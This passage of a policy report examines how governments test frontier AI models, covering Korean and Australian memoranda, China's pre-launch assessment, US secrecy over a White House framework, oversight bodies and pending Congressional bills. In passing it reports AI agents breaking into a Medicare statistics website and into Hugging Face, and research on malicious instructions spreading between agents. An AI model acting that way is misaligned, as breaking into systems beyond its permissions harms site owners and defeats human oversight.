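Like the US Commerce Department under President Biden's 2023 order, the ministry therefore gets a company's account of its own safety work, but it does not get the model. South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, and the act provides for one, but mainly to research risks. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, urges the legislature to authorise the institute to test models after deployment and publish the results. This would give the ministry a way to check companies' reports, whose accuracy otherwise depends largely on the companies' honesty. ITIF would also drop the computing threshold, because it considers computing power a poor predictor of risk.

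The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is putting off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The largest fine under the act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a very small amount for a frontier developer.

The memoranda may bring the institute closer to actual models. In June 2026 it signed one with OpenAI, under which the two will share evaluation methods for high-risk uses of AI and exchange technical information to build a framework suited to the Korean language and society (MLex, *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety*, 2026; Bernama, *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI*, 2026). Bernama describes South Korea as the fourth country to form such an alliance with OpenAI. The other three are presumably the United States,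 the United Kingdom and Japan.

The science ministry itself signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* reports that the partners will study AI's effect on cyberattacks and defence, assess the risk of misuse in Korean, and cooperate more closely, including on red-team evaluations of autonomous agents. Testing in Korean is a sensible speciality because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that makes up little of the training data, and an American or British evaluator is less likely to notice the failure.

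South Korea's best-known access came through a company program. On 3 June 2026 Reuters reported that the Korea Internet & Security Agency had secured access to Anthropic's Mythos by joining the company's Project Glasswing. Anthropic reportedly also planned to admit Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. The agency joined on the company's terms, as ENISA did in Europe. On 12 June the United States imposed its export controls on the newer Mythos 5.

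### Australia's memoranda

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced it in the National AI Plan of December 2025 and tasked it with testing new models, helping regulators respond to harms, and representing Australian interests abroad.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) was the first agreement under that plan. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it on 1 April 2026. Unlike Japan, Australia published the whole text, little of which concerns testing. The one clause on the institute provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. It includes no right to see a model, no timetable and no duty to report an incident.

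Most of the rest of the memorandum is about the economy. Anthropic agrees to run its Australian operations in line with the government's expectations for data centres, supports more renewable energy and transmission, and will explore work with the public service. The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect", and Anthropic gets no preference in purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions. Ruling out preference in regulatory decisions protects the government's freedom to regulate a company it is also trying to attract. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind has a similar clause, but it covers only purchasing.

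According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic said that under the agreement it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The signed text does not mention joint evaluations. Anthropic may well intend to do them, but Australia could not claim a breach if the company changed its mind.

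Microsoft's memorandum, signed three weeks later, is more specific. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the exchanges will cover methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. Microsoft also intends to study with the institute how people, especially young people, come to rely too heavily on chatbots or depend on them emotionally. This memorandum has no legal effect either, and does not promise access to models.

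### How the Anthropic text came about

Part of Australia's negotiation with Anthropic is public, which is unusual. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails from it under the country's freedom of information law. On 6 February, an adviser to Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, told Anthropic that the government had accepted the company's changes "with only two minor exceptions". Five days later she wrote that the text had in-principle support across the government, and that meetings on the safety institute's role and how it would engage with companies would follow over the next few weeks.

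So the two sides had largely settled the wording before they discussed how the institute would work with Anthropic, which probably explains why the safety clause is so vague. The later bargaining in the released emails was about data centres. In March officials asked how the memorandum could recognise the government's expectations for data centres, and the final text has a clause that does.

*Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a ministerial briefing from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, puts investment first among the government's aims. It says the memorandum will operate like a "head agreement", a general document under which departments and Anthropic may later negotiate detailed agreements, for instance on AI safety. A detailed agreement could include access to models, but none appears to be public. The documents released with the briefing include the agenda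 for a technical safety discussion with Anthropic. It set aside 15 minutes in total for model safety, evaluation and monitoring, and included a separate item on how the company would report a crisis that might affect public safety.

The timing of Anthropic's memoranda suggests that they also serve a commercial purpose. The company signed with Japan in the week it announced its Tokyo office, with South Korea around the opening of its Seoul office, and with Australia three weeks after announcing its Sydney office. Even without a binding clause on testing, a government gets a partner that knows frontier models well, and the company gets ministers' goodwill in a new market.

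### Testing on a small budget

Charlton told a conference in Sydney in mid-2026 that Australia's AI Safety Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). He did not name the models or say whether any were unreleased. The institute lists among its technical partners the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. One early project studies interactions among many AI agents, such as how a malicious instruction given to one might spread to the rest. Researchers can study this with models that are already on sale.

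Charlton compared AI with aircraft, which need a certificate of airworthiness to fly. But he stressed that the institute is not a regulator, and it does not certify anything.

In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said his institute would get their testing methods, expertise and information about risks. This is probably worth more to a new institute than another memorandum with a developer, because it can learn from serious mistakes the British have already made. But the agreements would not let the British pass on an unreleased model without its developer's consent.

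The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares its initials with the American CAISI but is unrelated to it, is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. Canada's main agreement with a domestic developer is a 2025 memorandum with Cohere, a Toronto company, about using AI in the public service and building up Canada's AI industry. Like much of the Australian text, the memorandum is industrial policy.

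ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, compares the institutes' budgets in Australian dollars. Australia's institute has $29.4 million over four years, or a little over $7 million a year. Canada's has about $50 million over five years, and Singapore's gets about $11 million a year. Britain allocated about $460 million to its institute in a single spending review. The smaller institutes have good reason to specialise and to use each other's tests.

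### After the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and for its slow response. Australia had no published memorandum with OpenAI, and its memorandum with Anthropic would not have helped. When the Anthropic memorandum was signed, a critic of it quoted in AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* said the country needed to know "Google, OpenAI and everybody else's models are safe too".

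On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a plan to regulate frontier AI companies by law instead of relying on their goodwill. A new regulator would enforce standards on every such company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to control security throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the regulator could penalise a company that refused to let the AI Safety Institute independently check its models.

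This would move Australia from one of the weakest arrangements to something close to the European one. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. This is still only a plan. The government has not detailed the penalties, and its announcement leaves open whether the checks would come before or after a model's release. The head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralson, asked where the staff would come from, which is a fair question because the institute's budget is only $7 million a year. The Australian standards, like a British access law, could conflict with a US export-control order.

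### China's assessment before launch

In China, the lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot.

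In practice, a company with its own model goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data and tests its model against a government standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province. The application includes the assessment report, the test questions, a list of blocked keywords, the rules its staff used to label data, and the terms for users.
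3. Provincial officials review the documents and put questions to the model themselves.
4. The national CAC reviews the application. If it is satisfied, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
5. The company launches the service and displays the model's name and number to users.

A company that builds an app on a model already on the list normally registers only with the provincial office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services, and provincial offices had registered another 105 apps that year.

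The standard began as a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on it and took effect in November 2025. Officially the national standard is only recommended, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a number. The 2024 document gives a good idea of what the tests involve:

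| What the company checks | Sample | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by staff | At least 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is unacceptable if it falls under any of 31 listed risks. These include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, violations of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The first group is breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image.

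The last row of the table stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every political question. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. This helps to explain why CAISI found DeepSeek's models repeating Communist Party narratives.

China therefore has a public pass mark, with published sample sizes and scores, which the United States lacks, but it doesn't cover the dangers that CAISI tests for. Under the 2024 document, providers should pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. The document sets no test or score for any of these, so a model could pass comfortably and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

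The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment. For services the Measures cover, the authorities can inspect a provider, require it to explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so in practice the system governs Chinese companies.

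The Measures use the term "filing" rather than "licensing", and the White House also insists that its early-access framework is not a licence. The difference is that a Chinese company can read most of the requirements before it applies. But it has less protection if officials turn it down, since they can keep asking for changes and do not publish their reasons.

### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects most of the testing institutes. Its founding members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names.

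The network's members have run three rounds of joint tests. The first was the American, British and Singaporean trial on Llama 3.1. In the second, led by Singapore and Japan, members tested two models in ten languages, including Korean, Malay and Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. The third round tested AI agents, and Australia's AI Safety Institute lists data leaks, fraud and cyber threats among the risks covered. Each time, the main aim was to improve the tests. If institutes in two countries get different scores from the same model, they can look for the cause, such as a poor translation or a different setting. NIST reports that the network has also published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement.

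The network has no right of its own to access models. No treaty or statute gives it powers, and no developer is known to have signed an agreement with it. Each member has whatever access its own law or memoranda allow. If Anthropic gives the British institute an unreleased model to test, the institute would need Anthropic's permission to share it with Kenya or Canada. Joint tests therefore tend to use models that every member can already obtain. A country without access of its own can learn from the network how to test a frontier model, but it still has to find a developer willing to provide one.

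### The arrangements compared

| Country | Body | Instrument | Binding? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably not | Summaries only |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act | Yes, though the ministry is deferring most fines | Yes |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT (Anthropic), Korea AI Safety Institute (OpenAI) | Memoranda | Probably not | Described in announcements |
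| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft | No | In full |
| Australia | Planned regulator, with the AI Safety Institute | Proposed safety and security standards | Would be, if Parliament passes them | Outline only |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Agreement with Australia | Not stated | Described in a speech |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment and filing before launch | Yes | Rules and list of services, but not the assessments |
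| Network members | International network | Joint tests and shared practices | No | Results and lists of practices |

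## Who checks the arrangements, and what is made public?

To judge a government's arrangement with a frontier developer, an outsider needs to see the text of the agreement, the testing method, the results, the developer's response to them, and any decision the government then made. No American arrangement is public in all five respects. The White House has been the most secretive. It finished its framework for reviewing unreleased models by August 2026 and, three months later, refused to give any of it to a nonprofit that had sued for a copy.

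| What an outsider needs | CAISI's tests of American models | White House review of unreleased models | Export controls on Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the agreement or order | Not public. NIST has published only announcements | Executive order public, framework withheld | Public, because the press published the letter |
| Test method | Partly public, in draft guidance and past reports | Classified | Not public |
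| Results | Public for two models tested before release in 2024, then only comparison scores | Not public | Not public, though both sides have described them |
| Developer's response | Public when the developer chooses to report it | Not public | Partly public. Anthropic listed its commitments |
| Decision | None to publish, since CAISI does not approve models | Names of trusted partners withheld | Public |

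The export controls were the harshest of these measures and are also the best documented, because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two models had become unavailable and Bloomberg published the letter. The Commerce Department contributed little to this record. Neither side has much reason to publicise a voluntary arrangement that both are content with.

The Congressional Research Service noted in July that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI has not broken any known promise by withholding its results from the public.

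### The refusal to publish the framework

Officials told a handful of companies on 4 August that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it, Semafor reported. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the tests or when companies would start using the framework. Defenders of the decision not to publish cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

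Some of the first objections came from people who usually favour light regulation. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the document. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision disappointing.

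In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. According to the technology site TNW, the groups were united on process rather than substance, arguing that a government has a duty to share how it reviews frontier models. Semafor linked the growing pressure to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to the release of OpenAI's Astra model. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it.

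Two Democratic senators then wrote to administration officials to ask about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The question was reasonable because several of the largest developers had reportedly commented on a draft. No answer appears to be public.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group is not seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold for covered models, and quotes an unnamed White House official who reportedly said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to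 broadcast them to everyone".

The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, went through them and could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

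On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four agencies, withheld everything else they had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. That agreement probably settled what the agencies would look for and when they would answer. The nonprofit had narrowed its request that month, but the government can still claim exemptions from a narrower request.

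The government did have to describe each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its list:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, another statute, privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Privilege |
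| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security, another statute, confidential business information |

The listed messages began the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first approved customers, and more than a month before officials finished the framework. Bot Mutiny describes the partners in these messages as "cleared" for early access. That description is closer to Axios's report that the government approved OpenAI's first customers than to OpenAI's milder statement that it had shared their names. However, the government's letter does not identify the models.

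The only record the government cited for the scheme's legal authority was the draft order, which includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. A voluntary scheme may not need much authority, because the agencies are only inviting companies to take part. If officials have a fuller legal analysis, the government did not cite it.

### Can the government keep the framework secret?

The national security exemption is the government's best argument, because judges rarely second-guess officials about what would harm national security. But it protects only information that the government has properly classified, and the official's remark in August suggests that the framework was unclassified then. A 2009 executive order lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, provided a senior official takes part. Doing so here would be odd, because officials had just gone through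 the document with companies whose staff mostly have no security clearance.

The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. It is not obvious how a framework written by officials would count as such information.

It is also unclear whether the government can withhold the framework as privileged. The privilege for internal deliberations covers advice given before a decision, but officials had called this framework final. A separate privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge on the court now hearing Protect Democracy's case ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely.

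Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by early November. The judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part that the exemptions do not cover. The government says it cannot separate out any such part.

### CAISI's budget and leadership

Secrecy would matter less if the body doing the testing were strong and independent, but CAISI is currently neither. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November 2026. Its first director this year lasted four days, and its second, Chris Fall, lasted three months. When Fall resigned in July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

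The Associated Press calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its independence looks fragile now that officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or alter or mute findings to please the industry. Other people thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

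The centre would be more useful to the government if it were well funded and its warnings reached the president. But the White House could also soften the centre's findings, and the public would have no way to tell unless the centre could publish them itself.

### Has CAISI stopped publishing?

The Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. According to earlier news reports, an instruction to stop publishing evaluations came in June.

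The centre's publications don't fit a complete halt. It published results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the reported instruction, and NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Work on guidance has also continued. NIST is taking comments on its draft about measuring uplift until February 2027. Agencies rarely leave a draft open for more than a few months, so it probably issued this one in the autumn. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page that the agency last edited on 30 September 2026, still lists testing and evaluation among its activities.

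So the halt seems to apply to some evaluations, and not to guidance. That is less alarming than the headline, but guidance on how to test a model doesn't reveal what a test found. CAISI last published a pre-deployment evaluation of an American model in December 2024, so whatever officials ordered in June 2026 did not interrupt a steady flow of these reports.

### What Congress has done

Congressional committees have the broadest powers of review. They can call witnesses, issue subpoenas, and refuse to fund a programme. The intelligence committees can also read classified material, so they are the natural choice to examine the NSA's benchmark.

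So far, members of Congress have mostly asked questions. A House committee questioned the head of BIS about the Fable order, and four House members sent Commerce Secretary Lutnick twelve questions about it. The inquiries about CAISI's reports came in August, and the senators' letter came in October. An agency can ignore a letter from individual members much more easily than a subpoena, and no committee is known to have subpoenaed the framework.

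Congress also has some leverage over the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump's June order created. The White House launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE, without naming the participating companies or publishing their terms. Protect Democracy points out that companies share information with the clearinghouse under legal protections that Congress must keep renewing, and that were due to expire at the end of September. A senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Congress could have demanded the terms before agreeing to renew the protections.

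### Auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and has a legal right to see most of their records. It could examine whether CAISI has enough staff to do its job, how many tests it finishes before a model's launch, and whether developers fix the problems it finds. The GAO has less access to the developers' files, because its right to see private companies' records mostly depends on public money being involved, and the testing agreements may involve none. If the GAO sued for White House documents, the president could block the suit by certifying that the documents were privileged and that disclosing them would seriously impair the government's work.

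The Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog whose independence is protected by law, can investigate NIST, CAISI and BIS, and can subpoena documents from companies. It is therefore well placed to find out whether BIS relied on CAISI's analysis when it restricted Fable, as the head of BIS implied to Congress.

But neither the GAO nor the Commerce Department's inspector general appears to have published a review of the testing agreements, the framework or the Fable order. The inspector general also has no authority over the White House, which has no inspector general, or over the NSA, which has its own. If CAISI's senior officials move to the White House as planned, the Commerce inspector general will lose authority over some of the most important decisions about testing.

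### Courts

On 28 August a federal judge ruled that the administration's attempts to punish Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

That case reached a judge because Anthropic decided to fight. A developer that is satisfied with a private agreement has no reason to challenge it, and an outsider who only thinks the tests are too weak will rarely have legal standing to sue. But anyone can use the freedom-of-information law without showing harm, so for now Protect Democracy's suit is the most likely way for a court to make the framework's terms public.

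### Britain and the European Union

British scrutiny has been more regular but has also produced few documents about testing. Ministers answer written questions about how many models UK AISI has tested, and in November the prime minister took questions about AI from a parliamentary committee. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, could examine the institute but does not appear to have published a report devoted to it. The Commons business committee has focused on powers the government lacks, while the more pressing complaint in the United States is that nobody can see how officials use the influence they already have.

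In the EU, the law provides many of the checks. The Commission must give reasons for its demands, and the Court of Justice can review its fines, but these rules mainly protect developers. Companies that signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office detailed reports on each advanced model, but the Office must protect their business secrets. The code requires the companies to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Europeans can therefore read the rules, which Americans cannot, but they may not learn much more about a particular model.

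### The case for secrecy

Some of this material should stay secret. The NSA's benchmark would lose much of its value if it were public. Publishing a report that a model has found a flaw in hospital software would be dangerous until someone had fixed the flaw. Developers also have legitimate secrets, such as how a model works and when they plan to release it.

A harder problem is that the prospect of publication may make developers less candid. An engineer who expects a public report may have a lawyer check every answer, while a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation needs engineers to raise problems before anyone asks. OpenAI might have been less open about the two vulnerabilities it worked on with CAISI if the centre had planned to announce them the next day. But OpenAI later credited the work in public, which suggests that developers mainly object to disclosure before they have fixed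 the problem.

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident is further evidence that reports can be candid even when they are published. Protect Democracy notes that the company published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. METR and Redwood Research, independent evaluators invited by OpenAI, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. A serious incident creates pressure to explain that a routine test does not, so reports on routine tests may be less detailed.

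None of these reasons justifies hiding the whole procedure. A company can learn how to ask for a review, how long the review takes, and how to appeal a mistake without seeing the benchmark. A few details, such as where the government stores models, might help an attacker, but officials could black those out. The fact that the framework is still changing is also a weak reason for secrecy, because agencies routinely publish drafts, and NIST has done so throughout its work on AI testing.

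### What secrecy costs

The most practical problem is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes. Independent evaluators don't know whether the government tests for the kind of escape that happened at OpenAI, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume officials have filled. State legislators don't know what federal agencies already cover.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find and fix its own weaknesses first. If its competitors can't see the criteria for trusted partners, they can't tell whether the bank was chosen for its qualifications or its connections. The risk is greater because Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay in releasing a model could affect the share price, and a small group of officials and partners may know about the delay before investors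 do. There is no evidence that anyone has exploited this, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if someone had.

Keeping test results private also hurts the government. When Anthropic announced that CAISI's researchers had praised Fable's safeguards, readers had only the company's word for it. Even a good test does little to reassure the public if nobody else can see the result.

### Partial remedies

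The simplest improvement would be to publish the framework with its sensitive passages blacked out. The government could add criteria for trusted partners, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed, without naming the partners.

CAISI could return to its 2024 practice of publishing results for individual models within a few weeks of release. A short summary could give the version tested, the length of access, the dangers covered, and whether the developer had fixed each serious weakness, without revealing test questions. CAISI should commit to a timetable in advance, because if it can decide whether to publish after seeing the results, readers will suspect that it publishes only the convenient ones. The timetable would also need an exception for flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

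Where even a summary would reveal too much, publishing totals would still help. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, keeps its cases confidential but publishes yearly figures on how many it reviewed and how they ended. The White House could likewise report how many models it examined, how long it kept them, and how often it asked a developer to delay a launch.

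The public would still have to trust whoever wrote the summaries and counted the cases. The GAO or an inspector general with security clearances could check a sample against the underlying records and publicly report whether they matched. Congress can ask the GAO to do this without passing a law.

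## What would the bills before Congress change?

Congress can order an audit without passing a law, but only a statute could make a developer hand over an unreleased model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission to release a model.

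### What only a statute can supply

A commerce secretary could close CAISI today, but could not do so if Congress wrote the centre into law. Congress could also give it more money, though a law authorising spending normally needs a separate appropriation to supply the funds.

A statute could also restrain officials. Executive Order 14409 gives developers no right to sue, and export law exempts most decisions from ordinary court review. Congress could limit how long any restriction lasts and require officials to give reasons for it and defend it before a judge.

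In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The main argument against such requirements, as in Britain, is that compulsion may make developers less candid with testers. But a statutory duty would set only a minimum, and developers could still volunteer more.

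### The three bills compared

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet government safety standards |
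| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would also go further, because a developer today can lawfully release a model without asking anyone's permission.

SAFE is the broadest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the sponsors' outline on 19 November. The outline covers safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

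SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the pace of capability gains would be hard to enforce, though, because the measured pace depends on which tests are used, as the conflicting estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.

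Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if the president signed it on 1 July 2027, most duties would begin in January 2029. However, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after enactment.

### How FRONTIER would work

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. Trahan released a summary of her revision on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The July bill is the most detailed example of how a statute could limit officials as well as companies, though Trahan may have changed some of its terms.

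The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers in the July bill. Each higher tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by release, and report critical safety incidents |
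| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed private verifier for continuous assessment |

The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange task for a private firm, which would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death.

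A "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A verifier that found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

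Developers under an order would have protections that Anthropic lacked in June. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

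The July bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have helped Anthropic. Lutnick could have argued that it did not apply, because he based his order partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models.

Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for most other breaches would be $1 million. The public would get the reports on new models, redacted audit reports and a register of developers. But according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would exempt the verifiers' assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders could not check the verifiers' judgement, which is the most important in the system.

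### One model under each bill

Suppose that in 2029 a very large developer finishes a model that is unusually good at hacking. Its staff plan to use the model for their own research from 1 March and to sell it from 1 May.

Under SAFE, government evaluators working inside the company would test the model before 1 March, because the testing duty covers internal use. The commerce secretary could block the model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous.

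Under MONITOR, a private verifier would examine the model, and the company could not sell it on 1 May without a licence. The licence is for release, so staff could apparently start using the model in March without one.

If the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July terms, the company could begin internal use in March and sales in May without anyone's approval. Its verifier would already be in place and could ask for the test results. If the verifier found on 17 April that the model could soon cause deaths by shutting down hospital networks, it would have until 20 April to refer the matter. A provisional order issued on 20 April would expire on 4 June. But if the model could only steal records from one hospital, the danger would probably fall below the bill's threshold, and the secretary could not use the emergency power.

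### Bills that keep government testing voluntary

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, was the forerunner of FRONTIER. It would write CAISI into law within the Commerce Department and keep its guidelines voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the draft would also move CAISI out of NIST and give it $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

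The government's testing would be voluntary, but according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers would have to publish safety reports, report accidents to CAISI and accept audits by private verifiers that CAISI licenses.

The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft without changes, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

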